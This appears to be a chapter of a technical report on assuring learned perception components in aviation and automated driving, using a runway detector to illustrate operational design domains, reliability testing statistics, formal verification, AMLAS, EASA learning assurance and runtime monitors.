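ISO 21448's remedies for functional insufficiencies include changing the system, restricting what it does and handing control to somebody else. The standard keeps these insufficiencies separate from the faults covered by ISO 26262 because the two call for different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that developers must then keep two sets of activities and documents consistent.

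### The landing cone

The most exact part of the runway detector's ODD is geometric. *LARD* (2023) introduced a public set of runway images, Landing Approach Runway Detection, and a *generic landing approach cone* defined by six numbers. Three describe the aircraft's position relative to the runway and three its attitude: yaw (how far the nose points left or right of the runway's direction), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (how far the wings tilt). Bougacha and colleagues found that sampling images from this cone produced unrealistic landings, so they revised it to permit less yaw and roll as the aircraft gets closer.

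| | Original cone, as Cappi and colleagues give it | Revised cone of Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km from the runway threshold |
| Angle of descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Angle to the side | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Yaw | Up to 10° | Up to 24°, falling to 18.5° |
| Pitch | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |
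| Roll | Up to 10° | Up to 30°, falling to 10° |

The aiming point is 300 metres beyond the threshold, the line where the runway begins. At the far end of the original cone, an aircraft is between about 210 and 370 metres up and at most 390 metres to the side of the runway's extended centreline.

Cappi and colleagues narrowed this ODD in steps. They required runways with a "piano", the row of stripes just past the threshold. They also required the whole runway to be visible and the aircraft to be in the cone of only one runway, because an object detector cannot by itself tell which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use. Finally, they limited the ODD, and so the system's use, to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, the program they used to generate images, could not produce bad weather or realistic nights. They could drop this last restriction after connecting their tools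 to a flight simulator.

Dario and colleagues checked the LARD training images against the original cone and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 (64 per cent) were inside it. They could check only the cone, because the data record the aircraft's position and attitude and an estimated time of day, but no weather or lighting. Their finding is compatible with Cappi and colleagues' report that the training positions spanned the whole cone, since images can cover the cone while others fall outside it. A safety case needs to establish both whether the training images cover the ODD and whether any fall outside it. Gaps inside the ODD leave the network untrained for those conditions, and images from outside can make the amount of relevant training data look larger than it is. Dario and colleagues removed the outside images before training their own detector.

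Training only on images from inside the operational design domain (ODD) may not always be best. Bougacha and colleagues labelled runways "Extended ODD" when the aircraft was outside the normal ranges but within twice their limits. They trained one detector to find only runways for which the aircraft was inside the ODD, and a second to find the Extended ODD runways as well. Of the 8,178 Extended ODD runways in the test images, the first detector found more than half and the second about 95 per cent. On a standard accuracy score for runways inside the ODD, the second scored 0.63 and the first 0.70, but this score counted correct detections of Extended ODD runways as false alarms. When those detections were not penalised, the second scored 0.70 and the first 0.69. Training on images from just outside the ODD therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little, and it helps when an aircraft drifts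 outside the ODD. At an airport with parallel runways, however, the extra detection may be the wrong runway, so another part of the system has to choose between them.

The edge of the ODD was imprecise even in these simulations, where a computer sets the aircraft's position exactly. Map sources place the same runway a few metres apart, so the same aircraft position can be inside the cone according to one source and outside it according to another. Bougacha and colleagues added tolerance margins partly for this reason.

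### From the aircraft to the image

A neural network receives pixels, so engineers must translate conditions written for an aircraft into properties of images before they can check a data set against them. Cappi and colleagues begin by using one matrix to convert the position of each runway corner into coordinates relative to the camera, and a second to project those coordinates onto the image. If the aircraft's wings are level, a distant runway straight ahead appears in the middle column of an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. At the limits of the original cone, with 10 degrees of yaw and 4 degrees to the side, it can appear about 220 pixels to the left or right of that column. The data set should therefore contain distant runways across that whole band.

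Weather is harder to translate into image properties. Mist or bright sun can be expressed as a range of contrast and brightness, but engineers have to justify the translation, and low contrast could also come from a dirty lens. For image content, Cappi and colleagues ask experts to sort visible features by their importance for recognising a runway. The runway's four-sided shape and main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks can support a detection, but the network must work without them. The colour of the surrounding fields should have no influence. Features in a fourth group, such as a highway's central divider, count against a detection, because a highway can look like a runway from far away. The lists depend on distance, because the markings that distinguish a runway from a highway may be invisible from several kilometres away.

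These properties require images that come from a suitable source, cover the ODD, match the expected distribution of conditions and have accurate labels. When Cappi and colleagues checked LARD, they found few images in which the runway appeared very large, as it does from close up. The runways in the real photographs also sat slightly towards the lower right, apparently because of the cameras' position in the cockpit. They deferred checking whether synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough. Results from Bougacha and colleagues suggest that this question matters a great deal. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source, although the geometric conditions were the same.

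### Conditions derived from recordings

A list of ranges treats each quantity separately, but real conditions depend on one another. An aircraft's landing speed, for instance, depends on the weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the ODD from recorded operation. They treat each recorded state as a point in a space with one dimension per quantity. Around each point they place a smooth bump, which has the value 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps are wider where recordings are dense. A new state *x* then gets a combined score:

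α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

Here α₁(*x*) is the height of the first bump at *x*, and so on for all N recorded points. If only two bumps reach the new state, with heights of 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers use recordings they held back to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than an agreed share of valid states. If they know of states that must stay outside, they shrink the most influential bumps until those states score low.

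The researchers tested the method on data for the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose ODDs were already known. With a 10 per cent allowance for wrong exclusions, more than 99 per cent of the test states it accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid test states for the vertical part and 46 per cent for the horizontal part, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of the ODD. A simpler method, which draws the tightest shape without dents around the data, can include holes that should be excluded. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical data, the simpler method wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the points there. The bump method accepted 4 per cent, and less than 1 per cent once the researchers gave it points from the region marked as forbidden.

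The result shows which conditions have been common in operation, not which are safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD includes dangerous conditions that appear in the recordings and excludes safe ones that nobody recorded. Such an ODD can reveal gaps in an expert's list, but somebody still has to judge which conditions are safe.

### Conditions missing from the list

No list of operating conditions is complete, and ISO 34503 states that the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) will in practice never cover everything a vehicle may meet. Learned components make the problem worse. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain, so requiring a complete ODD means requiring a specification they could not write.

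One reply is that ordinary testing has the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can enumerate every driving situation and that tests should instead cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Engineers can also search for scenarios they missed. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe, and the aim is to discover as many of the last kind as possible. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a framework that automates this search. It generates layouts with features such as hidden objects, clutter and narrow passages, and runs each one in a simulator. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the framework flags the layout as a newly found unsafe scenario and saves it so that engineers can reproduce the failure.

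A search like this can find only conditions that the simulator can produce. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, reports that no mature method yet exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. The objection therefore rules out any claim that the list is complete, but not a safety case that allows for unforeseen conditions and relies on protection against errors (premise 4) and checks in service (premise 6) to deal with them.

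### Conditions that nobody can sense

A limit is useful during operation only if someone can tell when the system has crossed it. ISO 34503 does not cover requirements for monitoring ODD conditions, so a maker can follow the standard and still write a limit that no sensor on the vehicle can check. Road grip is an example. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists reasons why a car may be unable to determine how hard it can brake, including hot or wet brakes, cold tyres and worn tread. The braking ability of the car in front is even harder to determine, since its owner may have fitted better brakes.

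The runway detector has the same problem. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur and noise to test images, the aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so a check of the landing cone could not have detected the change. Monitors that examine the image itself may detect some of these cases.

The makers can also state limits in terms that somebody can check, such as the visibility reported by the airport instead of the contrast at the camera. But the report may be several minutes old, and fog can cover only one end of a runway. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that the boundaries of a car's ODD are themselves uncertain, because every decision in traffic carries some risk, and that cars therefore need monitoring. The safest response is to set the written limit well inside the true one, though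 this makes the ODD smaller.

### Narrow claims and micro-ODDs

A maker can nearly always make a safety claim easier to support by narrowing the ODD, but if the ODD becomes too narrow, the claim is of little use even though it is true. The first version of LARD covered only airports with a single runway, although Bougacha and colleagues report that airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. Their new version covers 260 of the world's busiest airports but is still restricted to good weather, when pilots can see the runway and need the least help. They present this version as a stage and plan to add night, cloud and different seasons.

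Narrowing the ODD also moves some of the risk outside it. The component may be less likely to err within the narrower conditions, but the system is more likely to be outside them. If fog appears on one approach in a hundred, excluding fog means that somebody has to handle an exit from the ODD on each of those approaches.

Koopman and colleagues show how the opposite policy, covering everything with worst-case assumptions, can produce a car that nobody wants to use. They examine a rule for the distance a car must keep from the one in front. If the two cars travel at the same speed *v*, and the car behind does not accelerate before braking, the rule reduces to:

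distance = *v* × reaction time + *v*² / (2 × own braking) − *v*² / (2 × front car's braking)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the reaction time is half a second and the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the following car can brake at 7, it needs a gap of about 18 metres. If it must always allow for ice under its own wheels and assume it can brake at only 2, it needs about 130 metres, even on a dry day.

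They solve this by dividing the ODD into *micro-ODDs*, each with its own strict limits. The car could use the shorter gap in a "dry, flat road" micro-ODD and a much longer gap in an "icy hill" one. Engineers can then try to prove the rule safe within each micro-ODD. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right micro-ODD, and when unsure it can choose a more cautious one.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give each micro-ODD its own conventionally engineered guard. In dense traffic the guard might combine radar with emergency braking, while on a highway it might use cameras to look further ahead and adjust the speed. A separate detector selects the guard, and they think its task may be simple enough to do without AI. That is plausible for telling a highway from a traffic jam, since a map and the car's speed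 would provide much of the information needed, but much less so for recognising ice, where choosing correctly brings the most benefit in Koopman and colleagues' example.

### Getting out

Leaving the ODD may be dangerous even if the system recognises the boundary perfectly. ISO 34503 calls for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves its ODD. In a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, the automated system brings the vehicle to a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping at the roadside. But stopping in a motorway lane in sudden fog might cause a crash. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews research showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops both affect safety after a fault.

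The same review describes systems that start to restrict their behaviour as they approach a limit, before performance becomes unsafe. The gradually falling score in Christensen and colleagues' method could give such systems early warning. But early warning is not always possible, because outside events can force a vehicle out of its ODD, as Koopman and colleagues point out.

An argument about leaving the ODD must also show that detecting the exit triggers a response. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through a safety case whose top claim is that a car causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. The original argument framework included claims about monitoring the ODD, but the example had to add a claim that a detected exit starts the minimal risk manoeuvre. Without that claim, the argument would not rule out a car that reliably detects fog but keeps driving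 into it.

The crew has less time to take over from the runway detector as the aircraft nears the runway. The ODD that Bougacha and colleagues use ends 280 metres before the threshold. At that point, an aircraft on a three-degree path is about 30 metres above the ground and, at a typical landing speed of 70 metres per second, four seconds from the runway. The aircraft therefore leaves the ODD during every successful landing, and the safety case has to specify who or what guides it from there.

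## What testing and verification can show before deployment

Premise 3 is that the learned component errs no more often than its requirement allows when it operates inside the stated conditions. The most direct way to check this is to run the component many times and count the errors. The number of runs limits how low an error rate this test can establish.

### What a test without failures proves

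Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λ is so high that this chance falls below 5 per cent, a test without failures would have been a lucky accident. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After n hours without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than:

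3/n

The target of one failure in a billion hours comes from a requirement that catastrophic failures should not be expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type, which together make 100 million to a billion flights. Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby use a less demanding rule and also find that testing would take too long. If testers know nothing else about a system, n hours without failure give only about a 50–50 chance of another n hours without failure. By that rule, the target requires a billion hours of testing, which would take more than a century with a thousand copies running day and night.

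Cars present the same difficulty, although the reliability required is lower. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate of fatal accidents at a little over 10 per billion miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car has no more than 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, its makers would need 300 million miles without one, and they would have to start again after any change that might affect safety.

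Testing works much better for modest requirements. In the earlier runway example, a monitor and an attentive crew allowed the detector one sustained error in 1,000 approaches, which 3,000 approaches without an error would support. Without the crew, the requirement tightened to one in 100,000, and the test would need 300,000 approaches. The detector also has to be much better than required to be likely to pass. One that only just met the first requirement would get through 3,000 approaches without an error 5 per cent of the time, while one that was ten times better would do so 74 per cent of the time. A single error in n approaches would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers then retrained the network to remove the error, the new network would be untested.

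### When the arithmetic applies

The formula applies to independent trials, and images are rarely independent. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second takes about 80 seconds to pass through the landing cone, so a camera recording ten frames a second takes some 800 images of one runway in one kind of light. If the detector fails because of an unusual feature of that runway, it may fail in all 800. Repeated landings at one airport may share the same failure. If errors depended mainly on the airport, and a detector worked at all 260 airports in the new version of the LARD images, that would support a claim that it fails at no more than about 1.2 per cent of airports, however many images there were of each. Even this claim would require the 260 airports to be a random sample, but they are among the world's busiest.

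Random sampling is difficult in general. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must draw cases from the *operational profile*, the mix of situations the system will meet in use, and that using the system haphazardly does not produce such a sample. Tests that concentrate on difficult cases help find faults, but their error rate does not describe ordinary use unless testers know how common each case is and weight the results accordingly.

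Testing also requires a correct answer to compare each result with. For runway images, that answer is usually a label calculated from a map. If an airport has moved its runway threshold since the map was made, the test will count a correct detection as an error. A network trained on the same outdated map may repeat the map's mistake. The test will then count that mistake as a success, and more testing against the same labels will not reveal it.

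Finally, test results predict future performance only if future conditions resemble those of the test period. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that engineers analyse the software and the test equipment for anything that changes over time, such as accumulated data or exposure to attackers. They conclude that these conditions make testing demanding even for a target as modest as one failure in 1,000.

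### Starting from confidence in the design

Conventional aircraft software meets far stricter targets than testing can establish because engineers also examine how it was designed and built. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called *conservative Bayesian inference* that combines the two kinds of evidence. Engineers first state how confident they are, from the design work alone, that the software contains no faults. The method then assumes the worst about the possibility that it does contain faults. With 95 per cent prior confidence, they say, n hours of testing without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely.

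A simplified calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the software never fails and a 5 per cent chance that it fails at some rate λ. After n hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another 10n is:

(0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−11λn)) / (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λn))

The most harmful value of λ is about 0.24/n, low enough for the fault to go undetected in the test and high enough for it to cause a failure soon afterwards. Even at that value, the chance of no failure in the next 10n hours is about 96 per cent. Testers who started by treating every failure rate as equally plausible would get only 9 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the prior confidence, so an error in it can change the result greatly. If the engineers should have been only 50 per cent confident that the software was free of faults, the worst-case chance of a failure in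 those 10n hours rises from about 4 per cent to about 40 per cent.

*Bootstrapping* extends the method over a system's life. In its first year, a new type of aircraft has few copies in service, and together they might fly 100,000 hours. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that year, and ten test rigs could complete them in six weeks. The first year's experience then supports a larger fleet in the second, and so on towards a billion hours. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, though he accepts it when it starts from justified confidence in the design. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that the earliest users bear more risk per hour, but they consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable at every stage and falls with experience.

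Prior confidence is hard to justify for a learned component. Learned perception is never perfect, so the chance that a runway detector contains no faults is practically zero, and the calculation above provides no assurance about it. Its makers could instead try to justify prior confidence that its error rate is below some very small number. But they cannot base that confidence on the tests they are about to run, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it currently infeasible to understand a machine-learning design well enough to justify it. Engineers may still be able to justify such confidence for a simple, conventionally written guard around the network.

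### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every image in a defined set, whereas a test only shows what the network does with one image. The most common property to prove is *local robustness*. For the runway detector, this might mean that no predicted corner moves by more than one pixel as long as each pixel of a particular image changes by at most 2 of its 256 brightness levels. The images in this set would all look the same to a person, but there are far too many to test.

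A toy network with one input, x, shows how such a proof works. One unit computes x − 0.5 and another computes 0.5 − x. Each replaces a negative result with zero, as the widely used ReLU units do, and the output is the sum of the two. Engineers want to prove that if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the output never exceeds 0.15. A *bounding method* passes the whole range through the network at once. Each unit can reach at most 0.1, so the method gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the output. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two units can never both be positive. A *solver* can split the problem into two cases. If x is 0.5 or more, the second unit gives zero and the output is at most 0.1. If x is less than 0.5, the first unit gives zero and the output is again at most 0.1. The two cases cover every permitted input, so the property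 holds.

Real networks have too many units for a solver to try every combination of units being on or off. The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks. Each network had 300 ReLU units, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to. They used it to prove several properties of the networks and to find inputs that violated some others.

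The ACAS Xu networks were unusually well suited to proof. Each had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers could write requirements in terms a pilot would recognise. One requirement, which covers a whole region of possible encounters, was that the network must not indicate that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives a network more than three million inputs, and engineers cannot write such requirements in terms of pixels. Proofs about vision networks therefore usually cover only particular images and others very close to them.

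Tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. α,β-CROWN, which combines bounding with case splitting, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025 and can handle some networks with millions of parameters. Researchers have also applied bounding to runway detection, to calculate a limit on how far the overlap between the predicted and true boxes can fall when the image changes slightly. Scaling to large networks is still a problem. In the March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA calls formal methods promising but limited to local evaluations for now.

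A network can be proved robust and still be inaccurate. One that reported the same four corners for every image would be perfectly robust but useless. If a detector is wrong about an image, a robustness proof may only show that it is also wrong about slightly altered versions of it. It is also common for a network to be right about an image but easy to mislead. The National Academies report that networks have not got much beyond 70 per cent correct on RobustBench, an established test of resistance to small, deliberate changes.

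For a landing system, these proofs are most useful against disturbances that engineers can describe exactly, such as a known level of camera noise. Fog, a resurfaced runway or an airport missing from the data alters the image in ways that a limit on the change in each pixel does not capture.

### AMLAS, from the requirement to the vehicle

Because neither tests nor proofs are sufficient alone, several organisations ask for evidence about how developers built the component. The York method AMLAS, published in 2021, has six stages. For the runway detector, they would look like this:

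1. *Scoping.* Developers take the safety requirement that the system's engineers have given the detector, along with its operating conditions and its place in the landing system, and state the claim that the argument will support.
2. *Requirements.* They turn it into measurable requirements for the model, covering both performance, such as a limit on corner errors, and robustness, such as the range of light and camera angles. Experts check that these preserve the original intent.
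3. *Data.* They specify what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. *Learning.* They choose a kind of model, train it, compare versions on the internal test data and record why they made each choice.
5. *Verification.* They check the finished model with data that played no part in its development, and with formal methods where these are practical.
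6. *Deployment.* They install the model in the landing system, test the two together in realistic scenarios, and show that the system can tolerate the errors they expect.

Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence and a template, in goal structuring notation, for arguing from that evidence to a claim. When the evidence falls short, developers go back to an earlier stage. For example, if verification showed large errors on wet runways, they might collect more wet images and train again. Developers are expected to justify their numbers, but AMLAS does not specify how many images are enough or what error rate is safe, because both depend on the system around the model.

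### EASA's W-shaped process

Aviation has long required development assurance, a V-shaped process in which engineers trace each requirement down through the design into code, then verify each level on the way back up. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation (2026)* argues that the existing standards are insufficient for AI because data, rather than requirements, drive the development. EASA addresses this with *learning assurance*, which aims to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the component performs well enough on new inputs. The V becomes a W because developers verify the network after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

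Developers first set requirements for the component, including its ODD and the quality of its data. They then gather and label the data and divide them into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data point with the others. Ideally, EASA wants the test set to consist of real data, with synthetic data added where needed, for instance at the limits of what an aircraft can do. This standard is hard to meet for runway detectors because their public data sets are largely synthetic.

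Developers must also show that the data cover the ODD. One method divides each operating parameter into bands and counts the examples in every combination. With ten bands for each of the six numbers that define the landing cone, there are a million combinations. The 7,868 LARD training images that Dario and colleagues found inside the original cone could fill less than 1 per cent of them. EASA asks for a more attainable evaluation at the end of the process, covering every pair of parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs, which gives 1,500 combinations of bands. But a test that covered all of them could still miss an error that appears only when an aircraft is far away, low and banked at the same time. EASA also reports from a European research project that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work, case by case.

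Before training, developers choose the type of network and set its expected performance. They must confirm that it will not keep learning in service, because EASA does not yet accept such learning. They must also give a *generalisation bound*, a guaranteed limit on the gap between the error rate seen in development and the rate to expect in operation. One classical bound depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how complex a family of models is. If that dimension were one million, the formula in the concept paper would require more than 120 billion training images to limit the gap to one percentage point. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks. A separate test set gives a tighter bound. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard inequality limits the gap to about 1.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the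 network. This bound is still subject to the limits of testing, including the difficulty of obtaining independent images.

After training, developers evaluate the network on the test set and check that it remains stable under disturbances such as sensor noise and robust in conditions such as snow. If the results are poor, they revise the data or the training settings. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set, because adjusting a network after seeing its test results partly fits it to that set.

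The second half of the W deals with running the network on the aircraft. Converting a network for a small onboard computer can involve less precise arithmetic, which may change its outputs. Developers therefore repeat the tests on the converted network and check that it has kept the properties they verified earlier. They then check the verification itself, including whether the tests covered every requirement, and finally verify the component inside the complete system. Separate objectives cover explaining the model's behaviour.

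### Levels, limits and the state of the rules

EASA sorts AI applications by how authority is divided between the system and people:

| Level | Division of authority | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system assists, and people decide and act | A display shows the estimated position to the pilots, who fly the aircraft |
| 2 | The system can decide and act, while people oversee it and can override it | The autopilot follows the estimate and the pilots can take over at any time |
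| 3 | The system has full authority, with remote monitoring or nobody involved | The aircraft lands itself with no pilot on board |

These levels describe the human role and are separate from aviation's development levels, which depend on how serious a failure would be. EASA said in 2024 that it would initially refuse learned components at levels A and B, because it had little operational experience with its guidance and lacked ways, as yet, to meet some of the hardest objectives. That would exclude Paul and colleagues' runway alignment system, which is at level A. EASA would allow components trained on unlabelled data only at level D or below.

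EASA's AI rules are still at the proposal stage. The agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal, written partly in response to the EU's AI Act, sets out general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in Level 1 and Level 2 systems. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to them. A second proposal is to apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

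Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply its concept paper to a particular aircraft through documents it agrees with the applicant. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, and took comments until 12 August. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current AI roadmap. An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities still described it as proposed.

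### What a good process proves about the network

Following AMLAS or the W-shaped process makes some mistakes much less likely. Developers who keep their test data separate from their training data will not mistake a network's memorisation of images for an ability to handle new ones, and those who repeat their tests on the aircraft's computer will notice if converting the network to run there has damaged it. The evidence these processes produce also supports the test statistics, since an error rate means little unless somebody can show where the test images came from and who checked the labels.

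It is much harder to infer a low failure rate from a good process. Aviation's safety record supports relying on process evidence for ordinary software, but engineers also review that software's design. With a neural network, they review the data, training settings and test results, while the function that training produced remains largely unexamined. No comparable record yet shows that networks developed this way rarely fail in flight.

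Two runway detectors could be trained on the same images with the same settings but from different random starting values. The evidence about their development process would be almost identical, even if only one had learned to depend on tyre marks. EASA sensibly asks developers to analyse how much such random differences affect the result, but distinguishing the two detectors requires evidence about the particular network that will be used in flight.

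Most of that evidence has to come from testing. Suppose an airline group recorded camera images on 100 aircraft during ordinary piloted landings, and each aircraft made four landings a day inside the ODD. After 75 days, developers could run the detector on recordings of 30,000 approaches. If they found no dangerous errors and the approaches were varied enough to count as independent, they could claim a dangerous error rate of at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. Establishing a rate of 1 in 10 million this way would take about 205 years. If the landing system as a whole has to meet the 1 in 10 million rate, its safeguards may miss no more than one in 1,000 of the detector's dangerous errors.

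## Monitors that check inputs and predictions during operation

Premise 4 is that something stops the learned component's errors from causing harm. To stop an error, the system first has to detect it without knowing the correct answer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that engineers often rely on proxies for this reason, such as whether incoming data has drifted from the training data. A runtime monitor for the runway detector cannot measure the error in a corner's position, so it also has to use proxies, checking for circumstances that make an error more likely.

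### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the evidence they use:

- A *conditions monitor* checks whether the system is inside its ODD. For the runway detector, it might compare the aircraft's position with the limits of the landing cone.
- An *unfamiliarity monitor* checks whether the input resembles the training data. An input that does not is *out-of-distribution* (OOD).
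- A *model monitor* checks the network's internal values or outputs for signs that this particular network is failing. Its purpose is to reject inputs outside the model scope, where the network gives wrong answers.

The first two can reject an image before the network processes it, but a model monitor can do so only after the network has at least partly processed it.

Many methods published as "OOD detection" use the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify these as model monitors. An unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the value alone does not show which. Dario and colleagues therefore want unfamiliarity monitors to use only the input data and related measurements.

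### One method of each kind

The conditions monitor is the simplest of the three that Dario and colleagues built. They assume that a GPS-like receiver supplies the aircraft's position and an inertial unit supplies its attitude. The monitor compares the six numbers that define the landing cone with their limits and rejects the image if any is out of range. Engineers can verify and certify explicit rules like these much as they do other software.

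Rules become harder to check when they combine many conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets numerical limits on light, rain, fog, snow and speed for a self-parking car, then refines them by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives. Two of the resulting rules contradict each other as printed. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one puts any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little rain. A reviewer can find such a mistake because the rules are readable.

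For their unfamiliarity monitor, Dario and colleagues reduced each training image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of each number, then cut off the extreme ends of the curve, for example at 1 per cent. During operation, the monitor calculates the same four numbers for each new image and rejects the image if any of them falls in an extreme region. Because the monitor checks each number separately, it can miss an unusual combination, such as a dark image with far more edges than dark images normally have.

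Their model monitor uses *box abstraction*. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling developed the method in *Outside the Box* (2019) to detect objects of a kind the network had never learned. It works in four steps:

1. Run the trained network on the training images and record the values in one internal layer. Dario and colleagues use the last layer before the output and record one set of values for each runway the network detects.
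2. Keep only the values from correct detections.
3. Find the lowest and highest value that each unit in the layer reached. These ranges define a box with one dimension per unit.
4. During operation, reject a detection if any unit's value falls outside its range.

Suppose the layer has two units. In correct detections, the first ranges from 2 to 7 and the second from 0 to 3. A new detection with values 5 and 4 fails because 4 is too high. One with values 7 and 0 passes, even if the first unit reached 7 in training only when the second was near 3. The box formed by these ranges includes this empty corner because it ignores how the two values vary together. Dario and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting the training values into groups and replacing the one large box with several small ones.

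More complicated shapes could fit the data more tightly. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considers some of these, including polyhedra, but uses boxes partly because they need little memory and are quick to build and check. A box may also be too strict, since it rejects an input when even one unit is slightly out of range. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a more tolerant version that rejects an input only if more than a set number of units, such as two, are out of range.

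The second step, leaving out the network's mistakes, helps slightly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, used an image classifier that got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. These images tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Across 54 tests with several data sets and networks, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent. About 68 per cent of the monitor's rejections were justified either way.

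### Confidence, disagreement and geometry

Most classifiers already produce a number that looks like a measure of confidence. The network gives each class a score *z*, and the *softmax* function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Here K is the number of classes. If a sign reader gives scores of 4, 1 and 0 to "stop", "30" and "50", softmax turns them into about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A monitor can reject the answer when the largest of these numbers is below a threshold. But the network has no class for "none of these", so the three numbers add up to 1 even if the image shows an advertisement. If an advertisement got the same three scores, the network would also classify it as a stop sign with 94 per cent confidence.

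The runway detector in Dario and colleagues' experiment already discards any box with a confidence below 0.695, a threshold they chose to balance missed runways against false detections. Their monitors therefore have to catch wrong boxes that have fairly high confidence scores.

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that do the same task, often trained from different random starting values. A monitor can treat disagreement between them as a warning. For example, if only one network depended on tyre marks, the networks might disagree about a freshly resurfaced runway. However, networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, and the aircraft's computer has to run every network on every image.

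The known shape of a runway provides a more independent check. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that predicts the runway's corners and the uncertainty of each prediction. A monitor then tests whether the predicted corners fit the runway's shape. The test is possible because four corners give eight image coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and attitude. If no camera position and attitude could produce those corners to within their predicted uncertainties, at least one corner must be wrong. GPS receivers use a similar method to find a faulty satellite signal.

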